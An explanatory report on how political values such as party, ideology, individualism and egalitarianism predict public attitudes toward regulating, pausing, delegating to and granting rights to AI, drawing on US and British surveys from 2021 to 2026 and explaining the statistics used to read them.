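# How political values predict attitudes toward controlling AI and granting it autonomy or rights

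## What counts as a political value, and what counts as confining or freeing AI?

Political values are people's broad and fairly lasting views about government, equality, authority and tradition. Researchers have long used them to predict opinion on contested technologies such as nuclear power, and some now ask whether the same values predict what people want done about artificial intelligence (AI). O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, defined AI for their American respondents as computer systems that "perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence", which covers spam filters as well as autonomous weapons.

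Surveys differ just as widely in what they measure. One poll may record only which party a respondent supports, while another records agreement with a dozen statements about society. The AI question may be about safety rules for companies, a halt to development, letting a computer decide welfare claims, or giving a computer legal rights. Two polls that seem to conflict may therefore have measured different things. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) warns that results also depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they sample and when.

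### Measuring where a person stands politically

Party identification is the party a person says they belong to or lean toward. The British Social Attitudes survey, which the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) has run since the 1980s, measures it in up to three steps. Respondents first say whether they support any one party. Those who don't then say whether they feel closer to one party than to the others, and those who still haven't chosen name the party they would be most likely to support in an election tomorrow. Carabat, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *BSA 43*, count a party named at any of these steps, so a group of "Labour identifiers" includes both loyal supporters and people who barely lean toward Labour.

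Ideology is where people place themselves on a scale from left to right or, in the United States, from liberal to conservative. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues offered five positions, from "strong liberal" to "strong conservative". Self-placement is easy to collect, but it depends on people knowing what the labels mean. According to Cultural Cognition's *Key Insight* (2011), a note from the research group around the Yale legal scholar Dan Kahan, party and ideology predict beliefs about risk well among people who know a lot about politics and poorly among the rest.

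The group's alternative goes back to the cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They held that people readily believe in dangers when the belief supports the kind of society they favour, and dismiss dangers when the belief would threaten it. They described societies along two dimensions. "Group" is how tightly people depend on one another; where group is weak, everyone fends for themselves. "Grid" is how far rank, sex, race or office determines what a person may do.

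*Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* explains how Kahan and his collaborators turned these dimensions into survey scales. Group became a scale from individualism to communitarianism. Individualism is the view that people should secure their own well-being with little help or interference from society, and a typical item reads "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." Grid became a scale from hierarchy to egalitarianism, the view that wealth, power and status should be more equal between groups. An egalitarian would agree that "Discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem in our society," while a hierarchist would agree that "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." Respondents mark how far they agree with each statement, and the researchers combine the answers into one score per scale.

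Hierarchy and individualism scores overlap only partly with conservatism. Cultural Cognition reports correlations of about 0.4 for hierarchy and 0.25 for individualism, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. So some egalitarians want the government to leave people alone, some traditionalists want it to do more, and a single left–right scale describes neither group well.

The full individualism scale is a problem for research on AI attitudes because it includes the statement that government regulations "are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money". Anyone who agrees with that will probably also oppose government regulation of AI, so a correlation between the two answers would be close to a tautology. The scales may also be hard to use abroad. Douglas herself told Kahan's group that the items had an American feel, and Kahan suspects that they would perform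 poorly if merely translated.

British researchers mostly use a different pair of scales. The left–right scale has five statements about economic fairness, such as "Big business benefits owners at the expense of workers." The libertarian–authoritarian scale has six about freedom, order and tradition, such as "Schools should teach children to obey authority." Researchers score each answer from 1 to 5 and average the scores for each scale, with 1 the most left-wing or most libertarian. They keep the scales separate because, as *The Measurement of Core Beliefs and Values* (2009) reports, British attitudes to economic questions correlate with one another and are largely unrelated to attitudes on moral ones.

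The six statements used to measure libertarianism concern traditional values, criminal sentences, the death penalty, obedience at school, obedience to bad laws, and censorship. None mentions markets, so a socialist who opposes the death penalty and censorship can score as strongly libertarian. In American usage, "libertarian" usually means someone who wants free markets and a small state. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, expected British libertarians to like AI partly because it might increase market competition, even though the six statements don't measure views on markets.

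Religiosity is hard to measure because belonging to a religion is different from being devout. British Social Attitudes records religion as a standard background variable. Researchers can't use affiliation alone to distinguish a weekly worshipper from someone who reports the same religion but never attends, so studies of religious commitment need further questions, for instance on attendance, prayer or the importance of faith.

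### Four kinds of view about AI

Regulation means government rules on how companies and others build, test or use AI. Studies measure support for it in different ways. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked separately whether AI should be "carefully managed" and whether the government should regulate it, since a person can want AI to be overseen without wanting the government to do it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) separates support for soft regulation from support for strong regulation. Sippy and colleagues asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, offering options such as "Assurance that the AI has been deemed acceptable by a government regulator". This measures a weaker commitment to regulation, because people can find a rule reassuring without demanding one.

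Restriction means a slowdown, pause or ban on developing some kinds of AI. Survey wording often does not clearly distinguish it from regulation. Another option on Sippy and colleagues' list combined laws that prohibit certain uses with laws that guide all uses, neither of which is the same as halting development. A respondent who ticked it might have had either kind of law in mind.

Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people would otherwise make. Dong and Conway studied attitudes among 500 people in each of 20 countries to AI in six occupations: doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist. People's views on delegation may differ from their views on regulation, as when someone who thinks technology firms don't need inspectors opposes letting a program sentence a defendant.

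Moral and legal standing is the least familiar of the four. Moral consideration means counting an entity's interests for their own sake, while legal personhood means the law recognises an entity as able to hold rights or duties. An entity can have one without the other. A company can own property and be sued, although nobody thinks it feels pain. Many people think a laboratory mouse's pain matters, even though the mouse is not a legal person. A survey question about "rights for AI" could refer to either kind of standing.

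Attitudes toward AI don't all fit on one line from confining it to freeing it. Ruth, for example, is an invented respondent, a retired nurse who thinks AI companies are reckless and that some future system might be able to suffer. She wants licences and inspections for powerful systems, and she supports a pause on the most capable ones to protect both the public and whatever the companies might create. She thinks no computer should decide who gets a hospital bed, and she would make it a crime to torment an AI that could feel. Her position is coherent, just as animal welfare law is coherent when it limits what owners may do because the animals' interests count.

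Ruth's neighbour Alan wants no new rules and no pause, would happily let software run hospital admissions, and regards every AI system as property. Suppose a pollster scored each of the four answers as plus one for freeing AI and minus one for confining it. Ruth would total minus two and Alan plus two, but the totals wouldn't show that only Ruth would give AI any protection.

### What cultural theory predicts

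Douglas and Wildavsky built their theory around environmental and technological danger, and nuclear power and climate change became standard cases. If a reactor or a coal plant endangers the public, that is a reason to restrict industry. Individualists admire industry, so they tend to doubt the danger. Hierarchists take the warning as an accusation against the officials and executives in charge. Egalitarians already blame industry for unjust inequalities and find the warning easy to believe. The American surveys that Kahan reviews fit this pattern, with more egalitarian and communitarian people worrying more about climate change, nuclear waste and air pollution than more hierarchical and individualist people did. In *The Second National Risk and Culture Study*, Kahan, Gastil and colleagues applied the approach to subjects as different as domestic terrorism and the vaccination of schoolgirls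 against HPV.

Applied to AI, the theory suggests that egalitarians will fear the technology and want it regulated, while individualists will dismiss the fears and resist the rules. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) starts from the same theory when it treats a person's worries about AI as connected with worries about other hazards. An egalitarian may distrust the firms that sell AI, but may instead hope that a machine will treat people more evenly than a prejudiced official would. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' American data support the prediction only in part. Because the theory concerns danger and blame, it bears directly on regulation and restriction and less directly on delegation, and it makes no obvious prediction about whether an AI system should have rights.

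### Reading the numbers

The simplest result is the gap between two parties' supporters. If 70 per cent of one party's supporters and 60 per cent of another's favour a law on AI, the gap is ten percentage points. Carabat and colleagues put the sampling error on each figure at about five points either way for a group of 500 people at these levels of support. The two errors combine to give the gap a margin of roughly seven points, so the true difference could plausibly be three points or seventeen. Small gaps between groups of this size therefore deserve little attention. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin on the gap shrinks to about five points.

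A regression coefficient describes how an attitude changes with one predictor while the model holds others, such as age and income, constant. Researchers often standardise coefficients so that readers can compare predictors measured in different units. This means expressing both the predictor and the attitude in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. A standardised coefficient of 0.2 for individualism means that two people one standard deviation apart on individualism, and alike on everything else in the model, differ on average by a fifth of a standard deviation in their attitude to AI.

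R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the whole model accounts for, from 0 to 1. With a single predictor, it is the square of the standardised coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.2 gives an R² of 0.04, or 4 per cent of the variation. The rest comes from other sources, including careless answers and chance.

Statistical significance means only that a relationship this strong would be surprising if the true one were zero. Large samples make even weak relationships significant. In a simple random sample of 3,000 people, a correlation of 0.04 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level but accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation. Some real results are nearly as weak. Sippy and colleagues found that left–right views significantly predicted opinion on mental health chatbots, but their full model, which also included age, income, education and other traits, had an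 R² of 0.01.

A low R² can mislead in the other direction too. If the two parties in the ten-point example are again considered, and are the same size, party would account for only about 1 per cent of the variation in support for the law, because most people in both parties favour it and sizeable minorities in both oppose it. Party would be nearly useless for guessing one person's view, but a politician who needs votes from both parties might still care a good deal about the ten points.

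### A difference, a growing difference, and a cause

Polarization is growth over time in the distance between political camps, so it takes at least two comparable surveys to show that parties are polarizing on AI. A single survey can show only that they differ. NatCen's *Age differences in politics* (2023) illustrates this with age groups rather than parties. On a liberal–authoritarian scale from 0 to 100, people over 55 scored 15 points higher than people under 35 in 1986, four points higher in 2008 and ten points higher in the 2023 report. The latest gap is therefore narrower than in 1986 but wider than in 2008. It widened after 2008 even though both groups became more liberal, because the young moved 16 points and the old only ten.

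The claim that values cause the attitude is harder still to establish. Kahan gives an example of a misleading correlation. Americans who said they knew about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, also tended to think guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease posed little risk. Their worldview, rather than anything they had learned about nanotechnology, explained both the claimed knowledge and the low concern. Party can create the same problem, because supporters may adopt a position after hearing where their leaders stand. Political scientists call such information a party cue, and a partisan gap produced by one may reflect little about people's deeper values.

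Statistical models seldom settle the matter. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that values shape views of AI, not the reverse. This is reasonable for a subject most people rarely thought about in 2021, but their survey did not test it, and they acknowledge that a model with different causal directions could fit the same data. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that support for legal rules depends largely on people's judgement of whether existing EU regulation is adequate, with ideology having less direct influence. That judgement may be a real intermediate step, or "the present rules are too weak" and "I want stronger rules" may be nearly the same opinion.

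Experiments do better because researchers randomly assign what people see. Kahan's group gave some Americans balanced information about the risks and benefits of nanotechnology and gave others none. Without the information, people with opposed worldviews held similar opinions. Among those who read it, the researchers estimated from a model that 86 per cent of hierarchical individualists and 23 per cent of egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. This suggests that early agreement about AI may not last once people learn more.

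In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method to compare regulatory schemes that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or industry made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Left-leaning and right-leaning respondents differed only modestly in how they chose between government rules and industry self-regulation. This difference is a correlation, because the experiment randomized the schemes but not the respondents' politics.

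## Do Republicans and Democrats disagree about controlling AI?

Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats want the US government to regulate AI, though support is usually higher among Democrats. In most national polls from 2025 and 2026, the partisan gap on regulation in general is 12 to 19 percentage points. The gap almost disappears on some safety requirements, such as an off switch for powerful systems, but is more than 20 points on whether AI is developing too fast and on limits to data centres.

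Americans usually divide much more sharply over regulating business than over regulating AI. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, asked 2,257 likely voters which of two worries about regulation they felt more strongly, once about AI and once about business in general (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). On AI, 71 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of Republicans chose the same worry. On business in general, 65 per cent of Democrats chose one worry and 61 per cent of Republicans chose the other. These voters did not simply apply their party's usual view of regulation to AI.

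### Where majorities of both parties agree

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026 and 12 per cent wanted less. Support for more regulation was 74 per cent among Democrats, 61 per cent among Republicans and 56 per cent among independents. Even among people who said they loved AI, it was 57 per cent.

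In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October, 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans favoured stricter government regulation of AI, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Congress had passed no law regulating AI by then, so respondents could ask for "more" or "stricter" rules without wanting very many.

Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues at UMass Amherst (2025) report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI in April 2025. They had expected a partisan divide but concluded that the parties were "of one mind", which overstates the agreement given the 12-point gap. Party had no significant effect in their statistical model, which controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. But party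 and ideology overlap heavily in the United States, so controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between Republicans and Democrats.

In a March 2026 Vanderbilt University poll, Republicans were, unusually, more likely than Democrats to favour regulating AI, by 61 to 56 per cent (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026). Across these four polls, Republican support for regulation ranges from 54 to 61 per cent and Democratic support from 56 to 80, so the gap varies mostly because Democratic support does. The questions differ too much for the later figures to show that Democrats have changed their minds.

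Republicans and Democrats differ least on keeping control of powerful AI systems. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that polls on AI to inform policymakers, reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents could agree, disagree or say they weren't sure about each statement, and the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) lists the exact wording. In the survey, 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Similarly, 84 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

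The institute did not define "off switch" for respondents. Its report lists several possibilities, including cutting the power to a data centre, withdrawing customers' access to a model, and controlling who can use specialised chips. Respondents who want an off switch might still disagree about who should control it.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. The gap between the two parties on the off-switch question is smaller than its margin of error, which is about seven points for groups of this size after weighting to match the electorate.

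Other pollsters have found nearly as much agreement on broad statements of priority. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May 2026 Fox News poll in which 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans said that protecting the public interest should come before promoting innovation. In a September poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), 80 per cent of Democrats and 73 per cent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation.

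Republicans and Democrats differ more on the pace of development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), from AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, reports on interviews with 2,140 adults in late September 2026. It found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. People who think this may not want the government to order a pause.

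The table lists these and other results in order. A positive gap means more Democrats than Republicans favour the position.

| Position | Poll and date | Sample | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the building of data centres | Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒, October 2026 | Registered voters | 69 | 43 | +26 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | 76 | 54 | +22 |
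| Coordinate with other countries, don't act alone | Fox News, in Balara, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | About 60 | About 40 | About +20 |
| Stricter government regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒, October 2026 | Registered voters | 80 | 61 | +19 |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, if the alternative is no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 73 | 56 | +17 |
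| More regulation | Navigator Research, October 2026 | National sample | 74 | 61 | +13 |
| Strict regulation | UMass Amherst, in Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | National sample | 66 | 54 | +12 |
| Focus on safety review, not AI opportunity | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 74 | 62 | +12 |
| Public interest before innovation | Fox News, in Balara, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | 83 | 77 | +6 |
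| Shared safety standards with other countries | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 55 | 49 | +6 |
| Guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 88 | 83 | +5 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 84 | 83 | +1 |
| Compulsory safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 72 | 72 | 0 |
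| Regulate AI | Vanderbilt, in Axios, March 2026 | National sample | 56 | 61 | −5 |
| Government testing for national-security risks | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 56 | 65 | −9 |
| Export controls on AI sent to rival countries | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 61 | 72 | −11 |

Democrats support controls more than Republicans do, by the widest margins, on data centres, the speed of development and working with other countries. Republicans are more supportive than Democrats when a control would protect the country against foreign enemies or other security threats. Question wording may account for some of the Republican lead. Before asking about national-security testing, the AI Policy Institute told respondents that the federal government was already working with AI companies on it. Because a Republican was president, this could have encouraged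 Republicans to support the testing.

Age divides Americans more than party does on some of these questions, though not always in the same direction. In the Fox poll, 88 per cent of voters aged 65 and over put the public interest before innovation, against 66 per cent of those under 30, a gap of 22 points compared with six between the parties. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, older voters were also much more likely to be concerned about AI than excited by it. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60.

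People who agree that someone should control AI may still disagree about who should do it. In a Fox poll, 54 per cent of voters said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for controlling AI, 51 per cent said the federal government and 39 per cent said the states. When Navigator let respondents pick three bodies they trusted to regulate AI, nearly half picked independent experts outside government and industry, and a third picked a new federal agency. Support for outside experts may help to explain why 86 per cent of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) backed independent safety standards for AI companies.

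### When control has a price

Respondents can want both strict rules and American leadership unless a pollster makes them choose, as Politico did in a September 2026 poll. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk. Donald Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead over China and other countries. One poll cannot establish the polarization that Goddard's title describes.

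A poll by another firm, Change Research, found more support for control. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to object, but more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them.

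The Politico question was about slowing down, while the Change Research question was about stricter rules. Some voters may accept regulation despite the risk of falling behind, but still oppose restriction.

A Fox poll in December 2025 asked voters a different question, whether to develop AI carefully or to develop it fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. Balara (2025) reports that majorities in every group did so, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed. "Careful" is an appealing word, and respondents could choose it without accepting that China would get ahead.

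China is also a reason for some Republicans to want more control. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls (72 to 61 per cent) and to support making AI companies protect their systems against foreign theft (71 to 65 per cent). About three-quarters of each party chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies over giving developers freedom to innovate. A Republican who opposes slowing American companies may therefore be willing to regulate what those companies sell abroad.

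In the Fox poll, one of the clearest partisan splits was over international coordination. Six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Voters as a whole divided 51 to 49.

Republicans and Democrats disagreed less when the AI Policy Institute asked them about shared safety standards. The question compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, but also included the objection that foreign governments could gain influence over American companies while China carried on without restrictions. Both parties still supported the standards, Republicans by 49 per cent to 33 and Democrats by 55 to 28.

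Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports even more agreement. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked people in competitive states and districts about treaties to regulate large-scale AI programs and to ban weapons that fire without a direct human command. In nearly every place surveyed, two-thirds of Republicans and two-thirds of Democrats supported both. Republicans who prefer in the abstract that the United States act independently may still support a particular treaty, especially one that also binds other countries.

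Republicans disagree more with one another than with Democrats about whether federal law should override state AI laws (pre-emption). In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16 per cent of Democrats and 20 per cent of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI. About half of each party would let states regulate it until Congress passes a law, and a fifth would let them set their own rules without that limit.

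The institute combines the last two groups to report that 70 per cent of voters want states to keep some authority. It would be equally fair to combine the middle group with those who would bar the states at once, and report that 66 per cent want states to have no role once Congress acts. The poll gives little support to an immediate ban on state laws, but it does not show that voters want a permanent patchwork of them.

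*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) tested how voters would respond to politicians who support an override. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, with extra respondents in Michigan and five Republican states. They found that 62 per cent of voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home.

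Each respondent then learned one position held by a candidate for Congress and said whether it made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. The candidate supported limiting state AI laws, making AI companies liable for harm to children, or speeding up permits for power plants serving data centres. The researchers randomly assigned both the position and the candidate's party. Each position's score was the share of "more likely" answers minus the share of "less likely" answers.

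Supporters of both parties favoured candidates who backed making companies liable for harm to children. Democrats opposed candidates who backed override. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about it, but those in the 17 states where Trump did best strongly disliked Republican candidates who backed it, while those in the most Democratic states favoured them.

One plausible explanation is that an override takes power from Republican legislatures in the first group of states and from Democratic ones in the second. The experiment did not test this, and the comparison between states shows only a correlation. Toscano and Stone also warn against taking people's statements about changing their vote too literally.

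### How firm is the agreement?

The questions with the highest support are among the easiest to criticise. The AI Policy Institute's three agree-or-disagree statements about human control were all in favour of more of it, and none came with an argument against. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements whatever the subject (acquiescence), so the overall agreement of 82 to 86 per cent is probably somewhat inflated. In one statement, the call for Congress to act also followed an assertion that there was "a serious risk of losing control".

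Responses to other questions in the same poll somewhat weaken this objection. One question described a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release, and included the criticism that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Even so, 72 per cent of each party supported the bill. Across eight differently worded questions on federal oversight, overall support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent.

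The 78 per cent figure comes from a choice between no regulation and compulsory safeguards to prevent AI from helping to create biological weapons and from escaping human control. Respondents were given a much weaker case for no regulation. They were told that users would be responsible for illegal acts, but not of any benefit to innovation or prices. The institute says it paired most options with their strongest objection, but it didn't do so here.

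Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems depends heavily on the alternative. When the alternative was no regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans chose the ban. When it was compulsory safeguards, only 26 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans did. Changing the alternative lowered support by 47 points among Democrats and 38 among Republicans, while the parties differed by at most 17 points on either question. Both parties preferred safeguards to a ban, and most Republicans supported a ban only when the alternative was no regulation.

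Several sponsors also have a stake in the result, and the AI Policy Institute describes its findings more favourably than its figures justify. *The AI Safety Majority* calls partisan differences "negligible" and puts the widest at 11 points, on export controls, but the institute's full results include the 17-point gap on a ban. According to one chart heading, each oversight measure has more than 65 per cent support among Republicans, but only 62 per cent of them chose compulsory over voluntary review, and 61 per cent chose government-led over company-led standards.

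The institute recruited its respondents from people who had signed up to take online surveys. To support this method, it reports that the polling firm YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the questions in 2023. YouGov also relies on volunteers, so this comparison doesn't check the results against a random sample.

The Institute for Family Studies had publicly warned against federal override before it ran its survey. Toscano and Stone say they worded their questions as neutrally as possible, and as evidence they cite complaints from some respondents that the survey was biased in favour of AI. Those complaints are weak evidence, because people who hate AI may well see a neutral survey as biased in its favour.

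Pollsters without the advocacy groups' interests provide better evidence. AP-NORC drew its adults from a panel recruited by random sampling, and Fox has a Democratic firm and a Republican firm run its surveys together. Rasmussen Reports, whose results have often leaned Republican, found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI in September 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*). Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities of both parties said government had done too little. Advocacy groups may have exaggerated how closely the parties agree, but most Republicans do support regulation.

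The objection that respondents give up nothing by agreeing is harder to answer. In AP-NORC's poll, people could rate human control, protecting workers and economic growth all as very important. Questions about falling behind China do present a tradeoff, but the country or its companies would bear the loss, and the respondent's own bills would stay the same.

Data centres are a more personal issue, since people worry that one nearby will raise their electricity bills. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether to allow new ones in their community. If the data centres came without AI rules, 63 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans would keep them out. With safeguards that included safety rules and help for displaced workers, those figures fell to 44 and 29 per cent.

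With the safeguards, about a fifth of each party dropped their support for the ban, but the gap between the parties stayed close to 15 points, much wider than the gap on an off switch. Local opposition to a data centre is an imperfect measure of opinion about AI, because someone may object to the noise or water use and have no view on the AI systems inside.

Voters also give AI a low priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine *The Argument* in May and June 2026. In the survey, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and did name it.

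Jain's title is harsher than the result warrants. A voter may think extinction is likely but distant, or doubt that any politician can prevent it, and still care more about the rent this year. Even so, an answer about human extinction is hard to treat as a settled belief when it has so little effect on the respondent's other priorities.

Navigator let people choose five issues instead of two. The share choosing AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. In October, AI was level with crime and taxes but far below the cost of living, at 61 per cent.

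Voters attach more importance to AI regulation when pollsters ask about it directly. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81 per cent call it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 per cent of voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI safeguards. Neither question includes the candidates' other positions, so voters who prefer such a candidate may still choose another because of taxes, abortion or party.

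## What do individualist and egalitarian values predict in the United States?

A Republican may oppose a rule on AI because she distrusts government, likes new technology or is following her party, and a poll that sorts people by party can't distinguish these reasons. In the spring of 2021, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tried to separate them by measuring Americans' values directly. Individualists favoured using AI, as cultural theory predicts, but so did egalitarians, whom the theory expects to be wary. Conservatives were warier of AI than liberals but less willing to let the government regulate it.

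### What the researchers asked

They recruited 3,524 US adults through Lucid Theorem, an online survey platform, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, ethnicity and region. They also surveyed 425 students finishing a graduate AI course in Georgia Tech's online master's programmes. They call the students experts, although only 12 per cent worked directly in AI and most of the rest had other jobs in computing.

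Respondents answered the questions about values before the survey mentioned AI, so that their feelings about AI would not affect those answers. The survey measured four values, using four statements for each. The researchers adapted the individualism and egalitarianism measures from Kahan's scales and added measures of general risk aversion (caution about everyday risks) and techno-skepticism (distrust of new technology and the people who develop it). One techno-skeptical statement reads "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable".

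Kahan's short scales mix statements worded in opposite directions, so an egalitarian would agree with some and disagree with others. This mix produced unreliable scores in two small pilot surveys, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues kept only statements that an individualist or an egalitarian would agree with. They warn that their results may not be directly comparable with those of studies using the full scales.

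After reading a short definition of AI, respondents rated on five-point scales whether AI would benefit them, whether it would benefit society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government". They then answered the same questions about particular applications, each introduced with one advantage and one worry. To prevent fatigue, the researchers showed each member of the public only three of the six applications, so about 1,760 people judged each one.

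About 45 per cent of the public expected AI to benefit them, and almost the same share expected it to benefit society. The public strongly supported careful management of AI and supported government regulation somewhat less strongly. The students were much keener on using AI, scoring 1.17 points higher on the five-point scale, but their average support for government regulation was almost the same as the public's.

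### How much do the values explain?

To connect the values with the attitudes, the researchers used a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that a computer estimates together. In this model, a value can affect support for AI directly. It can also do so indirectly, by changing how much benefit a person expects, which in turn changes their support. With one value and one measure of benefit, the equations would be:

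benefit = *a* × value + background traits + error

support = *c* × value + *e* × benefit + background traits + error

The total effect of the value on support is then *c* + (*a* × *e*). If *a* were 0.3, *e* were 0.5 and *c* were 0.1, the total would be 0.25, with 0.15 of it coming through expected benefit. The real model has four values and two measures of benefit. It also infers each value from what a person's four answers have in common, so a careless response to any one statement has less influence.

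About half of the effect of background traits and values on support for using AI was direct, and the other half came through how much benefit people expected from AI. Expected benefit mattered much less for views on managing and regulating AI. Someone who thinks AI will be useful will probably want people to use it, but may or may not want it regulated.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested whether the values mattered at all by refitting the model with every path from the four values to the five AI questions set to zero. The table compares R² with and without those paths.

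| Attitude to AI | R² with the values | R² without them | Explained variation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 0.274 | 0.134 | 51% |
| It will benefit society | 0.262 | 0.110 | 58% |
| It should be used | 0.470 | 0.461 | 2% |
| It should be carefully managed | 0.235 | 0.090 | 62% |
| The government should regulate it | 0.201 | 0.084 | 58% |

Without the values, the model explained 8 per cent of the variation in support for regulation instead of 20 per cent, but it explained support for using AI almost as well as before. The table does not show that values matter for regulation and not for use.

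When the researchers delete the paths from values, the explained variation in expected benefit falls by half or more, as the first two rows show. The model can still predict support for using AI from people's answers about whether they expect a benefit. If an individualist expects AI to help her, for example, that answer alone can predict her support. But people who expect a benefit and people who don't hold fairly similar views about government rules, so deleting the paths from values removes most of the model's ability to explain views on regulation.

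The 12-point fall for regulation can't be attributed to politics alone, because two of the four deleted values are techno-skepticism and risk aversion. A person who thinks technology has become "unmanageable" is already close to saying that someone should manage it. The researchers removed all four values together, so we can't tell how much of the fall is due to individualism and egalitarianism and how much is due to unease about technology. Both versions also kept self-placement from liberal to conservative as a background trait, so the 0.084 still includes whatever ideology explains by itself.

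The R² for use deserves extra caution. The researchers warn that the model fitted the answers about use poorly. When they restored the values and deleted the paths from expected benefit instead, that R² rose from 0.470 to 0.774. Removing a predictor from an ordinary regression can't raise R², but here the computer fits all the equations at once. It probably distorted other parts of the model to reproduce the close link between expecting a benefit and supporting use.

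They describe the four values as "strongly predictive" of attitudes to AI. For regulation, that is fair compared with the other factors they measured, but even the full model explains only a fifth of the variation.

### Which way do the values point?

Individualists expected more personal benefit from AI and were more willing to see it used, as researchers have usually found with other technologies. Egalitarians also expected to benefit and supported its use, which is not the usual pattern. Techno-skeptics supported use less, as expected, while risk-averse people unexpectedly supported it more. These results control for the other values and background traits.

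On governance, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues single out political orientation and individualism, which they treat as signs of a person's general attitude toward regulation. They define individualism to include a preference for limited government, so finding that individualists oppose a government regulator for AI would again be close to a tautology.

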